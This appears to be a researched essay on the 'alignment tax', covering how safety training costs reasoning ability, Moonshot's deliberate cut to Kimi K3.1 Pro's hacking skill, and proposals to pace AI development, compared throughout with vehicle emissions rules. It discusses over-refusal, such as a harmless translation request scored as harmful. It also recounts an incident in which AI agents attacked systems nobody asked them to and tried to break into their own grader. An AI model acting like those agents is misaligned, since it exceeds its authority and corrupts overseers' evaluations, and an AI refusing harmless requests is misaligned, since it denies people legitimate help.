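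They tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). They also counted how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new questions. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
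| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips. It made the model very safe but halved its average score, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The 7-point figure is imprecise, because AIME has only 30 problems and the drop on it from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems.

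Two other models of the same size each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one lost 1 point and the other lost 8. The model that lost 8 points didn't become safer, since its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These results show what can go wrong, but they probably exaggerate how much capability customers of commercial models lose. Huang and colleagues deliberately simplified the process by doing all the safety training at the end, with no reasoning problems mixed in. They note that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, described a final stage meant to improve safety, helpfulness and reasoning together. Carmakers did something similar to the simplified process with the first exhaust controls, when they delayed the spark on engines they had designed without pollution limits in mind.

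### Methods that reduce the loss

The model that lost only one point after training on SafeChain was closely related to the model that had written SafeChain's reasoning. Huang and colleagues guessed that training on familiar text does less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a similar idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same type. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

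Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its averages afterwards, with three sets of safety data, were:

| Safety data | Original wording | Model's own wording | Loss that remained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 9.1 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 13.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 15.5 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal but only a fifth with STAR-1. The model trained on the rewritten data still refused almost all harmful requests on three safety tests. But on a fourth test, the model trained on R1-ACT gave harmful answers 40% of the time, with either the original or the rewritten data. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model start refusing, which suggests that it could already recognize harmful requests. If so, developers may be able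 to use much less safety training and reduce the model's capabilities less.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods it reviewed reduced the loss of capability but left a slight one. A method from November 2026 seems to remove it. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report safer behaviour, fewer refusals of harmless questions and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The largest has about 20 times as many parameters as the models in *Safety Tax*.

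Their method checks each small step of training for conflict. Let s be the change to the parameters that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, the product s·r is negative, and the method replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r

This removes the part of s that works against r. For example, a model with only two parameters might have r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 4). Then s·r = −3, and the corrected step is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). For a small step, progress on safety is proportional to the dot product of s and the step, which falls from 25 to 16. The corrected step therefore makes 64% as much progress on safety as the original and does no immediate harm to reasoning.

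The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the skills in the reasoning problems used for the check, which were mathematics, coding and other subjects where a computer can verify the answers. Sun and colleagues also train the model on those problems during the safety training, which may make up for some of the damage. If so, training on the problems alone would have produced a better reasoner. A buyer would not notice that kind of loss, just as drivers in 1985 could not tell how powerful their engines would have been without emissions rules.

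Outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests on leading closed models because the tests require the version from before safety training, which developers rarely share.

### The trade-off as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses the same idea of directions that agree or conflict to build a general theory. A model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and another to some capability, such as mathematics. Safety training can move the point by a distance of at most B, because developers usually penalize a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. If α is the angle between the two directions, the greatest possible gain in safety is

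ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔS is the change in safety and ΔC is the change in capability. If capability must stay the same, ΔC is zero and the most that safety can gain is B sin α. If capability doesn't matter, safety can gain the full B, and capability changes by B cos α. For different angles this gives:

| Angle | Capability change when safety gains the most | Safety gain when capability stays the same |
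|---|---|---|
| 0° | +B | 0 |
| 60° | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | B |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | −B | 0 |

When the angle between the safety and capability directions is below 90°, safety and capability improve together. At 90°, safety can improve without reducing capability. At larger angles, the last part of the safety gain reduces capability, but developers can often avoid this loss. At 120°, for example, a developer who gives up 13% of the possible safety gain can keep all of the capability.

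Young calls the trade-off at 0° unavoidable, but according to the equation, safety and capability rise together at that angle. The paper's "tax rate", cos² α, is misleading for the same reason. It is 0.25 both at 60°, where capability rises, and at 120°, where it falls. The rate measures how closely safety and the capability are linked, but not whether improving safety reduces the capability. Young does recognize elsewhere that the tax can be negative.

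The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes with model size. Part of the rate comes from real overlap between safety and a capability, and stays the same at any size. The rest comes from slight, accidental overlap between unrelated features, which occurs because a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions. If this overlap is random, it adds roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. For 100 capabilities, that would be 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384. A penalty that shrinks in larger models would therefore be like exhaust pollution, which engineers learned to separate from performance, while one that doesn't shrink would be more like crash energy.

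All this depends on strong assumptions. Safety and each capability must correspond to straight directions, and the main results treat safety as a single direction, based mostly on research into refusals. The theory covers only one layer of the model at a time. It also assumes that changes are small enough for their effects to simply add up, which is doubtful for training that halves a model's score. Several earlier experiments fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence because they would fit any theory that allows the trade-off to range from complete to nonexistent. Researchers could test the theory by measuring the angles between the safety and capability directions before safety training, then checking whether they predict which abilities suffer.

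### The case for a negative tax

Some researchers think safety training can make models more useful, which would make the alignment tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, bases this mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people preferred when comparing its earlier ones. The technique makes models less toxic and much better at following instructions. All the major developers adopted it, including some that the essay describes as hardly caring about alignment, because a model without it couldn't compete.

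The essay's best evidence is a 2022 experiment at Anthropic, in which training models to be helpful and harmless improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. According to the essay, OpenAI's o1 also reasoned better and was four times better at resisting one set of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from the Chinese company Huawei, also found that models can be both safe and capable of reasoning. Of 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models. But the study compared different models, so it can't show whether safety training made any of them more or less capable.

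Model size alone can't explain when safety training improves capability, because the models in *Safety Tax* had 32 billion parameters and still lost up to half of their average score. The type of training probably matters more. Anthropic trained its models to be helpful and harmless together, while Huang and colleagues trained theirs only on harmful questions and refusals.

One reader of the essay objected that training on human feedback teaches a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm. The reader argued that a model whose raters rewarded only helpfulness would probably be at least as capable, and that users often complain about refusals. On this view, the helpfulness training produces the gain, and the safety training still reduces performance. The essay's writers replied that the technique came from alignment research and that its benefits go far beyond refusals.

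Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. A customer would choose the finished product over the raw model, so the whole package has a negative tax. A developer deciding whether to add refusals to a model that is already helpful needs to know how much capability the refusals alone remove. Anyone estimating the effect of the emissions rules faced the same problem in deciding whether to count fuel injection.

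### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a deliberate reduction

Most developers want safety training to leave a model's abilities intact, but Moonshot set out to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the company can't withdraw it if people misuse it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily with more training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

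Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

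Removing the security material therefore eliminated 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.2, or about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it is still good at hacking. Its general coding skill probably carries over to hacking, which would explain why the removal had so little effect. If so, removing much more material would start to make the model worse at ordinary programming.

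The lost ability was itself the hazard, unlike when a model gets worse at mathematics because it learned to refuse. Some honest users still lost a useful tool, because security teams use the same skill to find flaws in their own software. Moonshot itself argued that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review.

Moonshot set its target by comparison with other models. It did not want an open release to be better at hacking than the most capable existing models, and said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The released K3.1 Pro doesn't beat that score, though it would have without the cuts. Attackers can download DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts probably prevented little harm. A target of this kind also rises whenever a competitor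 releases a model that is better at hacking.

The model's general performance was strong after the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, as 65.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points overall, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58. By 3 December it was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

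These scores rule out severe damage but not a small loss. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro, which had received far more training, scored 61.2%. The uncut version might have scored a point or two higher. Checking this would require its score on the same test, but the comparison Maier and Constantin describe covers only hacking.

Any effect on demand is just as hard to see. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. In the week to 22 November, two DeepSeek models took the top two places and no Kimi model was in the top four. Price is a more likely reason for Kimi's absence than hacking ability. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $10 per million of output. In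 early November, automated users on OpenRouter paid an average of 12 cents per million tokens, though that average includes stored text, which is cheap to reread.

### How users respond to refusals and filters

Users are likely to notice when a model refuses to answer a harmless question, but a reasoning test can't detect this loss. *Safety Tax* included a request for the "f word" in Spanish among its "harmful" questions, though a language student or translator could have a good reason to ask. The model answered correctly before safety training. After training on SafeChain, it still offered vulgar words but no longer gave the right one.

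Some safeguards would also remove features. The Huawei study found security risks in services that let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, because an attacker can start it with words of agreement. Blocking this feature would take it away from honest developers, who use it to make a model answer in a fixed format.

Spending provides some indirect evidence of how much customers mind safeguards. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). Closed models tend to have stronger safeguards, so the customers who pay most evidently put up with them. These customers may do so because closed models are better at difficult work, and would perhaps pay even more for the same models with fewer refusals.

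A better test would give similar customers two versions of one model that differed only in their refusals, then compare how much each group used the model and paid for it. It should also record what people were trying to do, because losing a customer who wanted help with a cyberattack is a success for the safeguard, but losing a nurse who needed to discuss drug doses is a drawback.

### What a system that does not act would give up

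In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader restriction than refusing particular requests. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but it would not have goals of its own or act to achieve any goal. They also suggested using it to check the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

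Such a design would score zero on a test like Terminal-Bench, because the model has to type commands and respond to the results. In practice, a person could carry out the steps the system suggested. The loss would then be mostly time, and would depend on how many steps the task needed.

OpenRouter's data suggest that this could be a lot of time. The company classifies customer accounts by behavior, such as how often they use tools and how quickly one request follows another. In October 2026, accounts that behaved like agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 6 turns and 1% of requests for accounts that behaved like people. If a person took 30 seconds to carry out each of 112 steps, the task would need almost an hour of their attention.

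Demand for agents also grew quickly. Agent-like accounts sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, but token counts exaggerate the change because agents reread their earlier work at every step. Spending reflects what customers value better than tokens or requests do. These accounts' share of spending rose from about a fifth to 54%, though they still made only 21% of requests. A ban on models taking actions would therefore put roughly half of the service's revenue at risk.

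The true loss could be smaller or larger. Some customers would accept good answers and do the rest themselves, and a person may already be supervising an account that looks like an agent. OpenRouter mainly serves developers, who probably use agents more than the general public does. Its customers could buy agents freely, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would pay for a system whose answers they could trust more.

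## Which lessons carry over to AI

The history of cars and trucks suggests that AI developers and customers would accept somewhat less capable systems if a rule covered every serious rival. This history is better evidence about ordinary AI products than about the most advanced models, because at that level a rule may not cover foreign developers, a small lead may be worth far more than a few extra horsepower, and a developer with a weaker model may also do research more slowly.

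### The argument by analogy

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Vehicle makers and buyers absorbed a loss of performance when a rule applied to all of them.
2. AI developers and customers are in a similar position in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore, AI developers and customers could absorb a capability penalty if a rule applied to all of them.

The claim about vehicles is roughly true if "absorbed" can include a lot of resistance. Carmakers sold less powerful cars but got the rules delayed for years. Most drivers in most states broke the 55 mph limit, and Congress eventually repealed it. European hauliers came closest to accepting a rule willingly, but their speed limiters removed little of the speed they could legally use.

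The claim that AI is similar is more doubtful. AI may differ in six ways: the kind of danger, the value of a small lead, how widely a rule applies, how hard compliance is to check, how easily the rule can be undone, and the use of AI to build better AI.

### Can engineers remove the danger and keep the capability?

Exhaust pollution was separable from engine power, so better technology eventually restored the lost power. Some AI harms also look separable from capability. Newer training methods teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with little or no damage to its reasoning. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that safety and capability were mutually exclusive.

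The essay favors systems that are safe by design over ones with security measures added afterwards. The history of cars is a reason for caution about that preference. Honda redesigned combustion so that its engine needed no catalyst, but the industry settled on attaching a catalyst to an ordinary piston engine.

Other dangers from AI are like speed, in that they come from the same ability that makes the product useful. Finding flaws in a program helps people attack it as well as repair it, so Moonshot had to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking to make it less dangerous.

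The danger of losing control of an AI system may be partly separable from the system's capability and partly inherent in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei notes that the damage was minimal but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. On this account, the harm depends on both the agents' aims and their capabilities. Better training might correct their aims without making them less capable, as a catalyst cleans exhaust. Until it does, less capable agents would do less damage, just as slower trucks do.

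Tests on current models can't settle which part matters more. One reader of the negative-tax essay pointed out that safety work could make today's models more useful even if a safe version of very powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. Congress faced similar uncertainty in 1970, but it set the limits anyway and postponed them when the engineers fell behind.

### Does a small lead decide who wins?

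A car with 15% less power still gets its owner to work, and a truck limited to 90 km/h still delivers its load. Many AI customers probably also have more capability than they need, since a model that scores a few points lower in competition mathematics can still write a good business letter.

According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. This was a rough test of whether customers would accept weaker models. Anthropic recovered well enough to go public in November, but 20 days is too short to show whether customers would accept a permanent loss, and they could use other companies' models in the meantime.

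The argument against the analogy is that AI developers may be competing for more than sales. In a 2019 forum thread, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, someone compared safety research to engineering a much safer car, which does little good if few people buy it. One reply was that the comparison fails because whoever first builds a safe and sufficiently powerful general AI wins. Such a system could control rival projects or buy them, whereas no carmaker could use a faster car to take over its competitors. If the reply is right, a penalty that delays a careful developer by one month could matter more than all the horsepower that American cars lost in the 1970s.

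The reply depends on the leader being able to stay ahead. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI development, predicted that gaps between companies would widen as the leader's better models sped up its research. *Thoughts on AI 2027* instead considers the leading companies close together and expects them to stay fairly close, partly because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. If leads stay short, a company that adopts a safety measure might lose customers for a while, but a rival wouldn't gain permanent control as a result.

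### Does the rule cover every rival?

The US emissions standards covered every new car sold in the country, including imports, so Honda and Volvo had to comply just as Ford did. A government could likewise apply its AI rules to every model on sale in its market. If the market was large enough, foreign developers would have good reason to comply.

But people can use an AI model to attack computers on another continent, whereas a fast car in Germany was no danger to anyone in Ohio. Governments also worry about which country will develop the most powerful AI, including models that never go on sale abroad. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that applied only in the United States and delayed its companies by longer than that could put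 the country behind China.

The United States could instead try to slow its rivals by restricting exports of advanced chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that such restrictions, together with the existing lead, leave room for reasonable precautions. But export controls are hard to enforce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

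If a safety rule made closed models less capable, users could also switch to open-weight models. Drivers who disliked the cars of the 1970s could keep older ones, but each served only one household and eventually wore out, whereas anyone can copy an open model and use it indefinitely. Open models do become outdated, so a new closed model with a small capability penalty may still be better than an older open one. In early December 2026, the open model K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, so a penalty worth more than three months of progress would make closed models worse than open ones, unless the rule also applied to open models.

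### Can anyone check the limit?

Regulators could measure exhaust in grams per mile and truck speed in kilometres per hour. AI capability has no comparable unit. A model can improve at coding while getting worse at something else, so a regulator would have to decide which tests count.

An AI system may also interfere with its own test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognized an official emissions test, but Amodei reports that in the OpenAI incident, the agents themselves tried to break into the system that graded them.

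In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone yet knows enough about assessing risk to avoid disputes over which models to block. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Chips are probably easier to count than capabilities are to measure, though a cap becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with each chip.

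AI regulators would have far fewer places to inspect than the police, who could never watch every road with a 55 mph limit, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Amodei wants each of these companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some regulators already have inside banks. The evaluators could check how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators and has since started working with them. This access could make it harder to cheat as Volkswagen did for years, because evaluators would see more than the results of an official test.

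### Can users undo it?

Many American car owners disabled their emissions controls. Users of a closed AI model can't disable its safeguards in the same way, because the model runs on the developer's computers. They can sometimes avoid a refusal by wording a request differently, but the developer can then improve the safeguards for all users. In this respect, a closed model is easier to control than a vehicle, which is used out of the regulator's sight.

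Open models are much easier to tamper with than cars. Huang and colleagues needed only ten minutes to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and removing the refusals probably takes no longer. Mechanics also had to alter each car separately, while one person can alter a model and share it with everybody. If altering a model cost $500 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be 5 cents per user.

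Users find it harder to add an ability that the developer never trained than to unlock one that the developer restricted. Moonshot left cyberattack material out of K3.1 Pro's training, so anyone who wants that skill has to assemble suitable material and train the model on it. Similarly, truck owners could reset a limiter more easily than they could fit a bigger engine.

### How much time a penalty costs

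For a developer in a race, the simplest measure of a capability penalty is time:

delay = capability lost ÷ rate of progress

In a hypothetical example, models improve by 2 points a month on a capability index, and a safety measure lowers one developer's score by 6 points. The measure sets the developer back 6 ÷ 2 = 3 months, so its safer model is only as good as the one it could have had three months earlier. If progress doubled to 4 points a month, the same loss would set the developer back only a month and a half.

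Fast progress shortens the time customers have to put up with reduced performance. Car buyers waited years for engines to recover, while AI customers might wait months. But fast progress doesn't protect a developer's position relative to competitors. A developer that is 4 points ahead and gives up 6 ends up 2 points behind, however fast the field is moving.

The formula assumes that the penalty doesn't affect research. But AI companies increasingly use their models to build better ones, so a company with a weaker model may also improve more slowly. Suppose the safety measure reduces the developer's progress by 10%, from 2 points a month to 1.8, for as long as it lasts. The developer then loses another 0.2 points every month, which adds a tenth of a month to the delay:

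| Months after the safety measure | Delay if research is unaffected | Delay if research is 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 12 | 3.0 months | 4.2 months |
| 24 | 3.0 months | 5.4 months |
| 36 | 3.0 months | 6.6 months |

A rival that started four months behind and ignored the safety measure would catch up after ten months. If both had to adopt it, the developer would keep its lead, but customers would get each improvement later.

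A loss of capability doesn't always compound in this way. Suppose the developer loses 6 points once and then improves as quickly as anyone else would from the same position. It will reach each later level of capability about three months late. If better models speed up progress, the gap in points will widen, but the delay will grow only if the measure keeps slowing research down.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show a similar pattern. Lifland considers requiring companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. A 14-day wait after every advance would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay roughly doubles from the first milestone to the second, probably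 because the waits accumulate. These figures are the middle of a very wide range and come from a model of events that have never happened.

Jan Leike noted that a performance loss would matter less in an AI system that a company uses for its own safety research. Such a system doesn't have to compete for customers, so the company could accept a weaker but safer one. Slow research would still be a problem if it let capabilities get ahead of safety.

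### Competitive methods or binding rules

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to reduce what developers must sacrifice for safety or to require all developers to accept the sacrifice. Paul Christiano argued for reducing it in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, first published in 2017. He wrote that anyone can avoid building dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much they have to sacrifice. Ideally, a safe system would be as capable and efficient as the best system anyone could build by any method.

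Christiano would also count a method as a success if the share of resources it needed shrank towards zero as systems became more powerful. For example, safety might account for $10 million of a $100 million project (10%), and later for $100 million of a $10 billion project (1%). Competitors could afford the later cost much more easily, even though it would be ten times higher.

Christiano set this demanding standard mainly because careful developers acting alone can't use methods that make their systems less efficient. Without coordination, whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems. Christiano thought that enforcing rules would be difficult within one country and harder between countries, since a less careful country might overtake one that held back its own industry. He also warned that people can easily underestimate the disadvantages of a method that isn't competitive.

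A summary of the talk by Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, describes two ways to make AI safe with less loss of usefulness. Researchers can design algorithms that are easier to align, or they can make existing algorithms safe. Carmakers tried both approaches when Honda designed a new engine and others added catalysts to existing ones.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that the companies might have to solve this together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

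Amodei's plan of September 2026 calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without companies losing their commercial advantage.

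Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, while Nvidia's head had already objected to slowing down. The US and Chinese governments didn't join in. Large trucking companies similarly asked for a law that would limit the speed of everyone's trucks. But most of those companies were already using limiters, so they had accepted the drawbacks before any law required them to.

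The AI Futures Project would accept a much larger loss. Its July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

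These positions partly overlap. Christiano also expected society to give up something for safety, and thought agreement would be harder to reach the more society had to give up. The main disagreement is over how much that will be. Companies can probably spend a few extra weeks per model on safety and still compete, but no company or country could accept a ten-year delay alone.

The emissions standards worked by combining the two approaches. The law spread the loss across all carmakers while it was large, and better catalysts then made it small. But Congress and EPA repeatedly postponed the limits while compliance was still expensive, and American regulators gave up on a speed limiter that would have kept many trucks below the legal limit. Both cases support Christiano's point that a larger loss is harder to impose, even when it applies to everyone.

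### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident prompted the delay, which is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

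Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (about 5% to 7% of the six weeks), or perhaps slightly more. The two views are compatible because the delay affects only one stage of one model, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

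Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sharply criticized the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Even over six generations of models, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

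Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another considered the transfer of researchers to safety work a further sacrifice, on top of the delay. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), but investors may have been reacting to other news or have thought the delay too small to matter.

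Restraint may also benefit a company. Some Danish hauliers set their speed limiters below the legal maximum to save fuel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks them to explain their choice to the employers they turned down, and says those employers then take more interest in the same practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the AI race by staying near the front, and that even its standards are far too low.

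Anthropic has been less consistent about accepting limits from the government. In October it circulated a draft bill much weaker than one already before Congress, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Six weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models.

The delay tests whether one developer, Anthropic, is willing to lose time. Its current models stayed on sale, so customers have given up nothing yet, and the delay doesn't show whether they would accept less capability. They will notice only if the next model arrives late and a rival has something better.

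### A bill to limit how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act would bind every leading AI developer in the United States. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published its outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stricter rules.

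A fuller draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The centre could also limit what goes into developing a model and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used or released them.

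A limit on capability growth would be closer to a truck speed limiter than to an emissions standard. The 1970 law limited pollution and left carmakers free to recover their lost horsepower. Developers could not use better engineering to recover capability lost to a limit on capability itself, so the loss would last as long as the limit did. But the draft also requires models to meet safety standards, which would reward developers who found cheaper ways to be safe.

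The draft also leaves the size of any limit to the government, whereas Congress wrote the required emissions cuts into the law in 1970. Flexibility makes sense when there is no agreed unit of capability, but it would give companies more to argue about, and carmakers delayed the emissions limits for years even though those were precise.

Public support might help the bill pass. A poll by Transformer, the publication that Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. But the 55 mph speed limit was also popular while many drivers were breaking it, so the poll is weak evidence that people would accept a less capable assistant themselves.

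Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. At the hypothetical rate of 2 points a month, models would improve by 36 points over those 18 months, six times the penalty in the example. Carmakers had a longer wait between the 1970 law and the 1975 models, but AI models can help develop better models during such a wait, which cars could not do.
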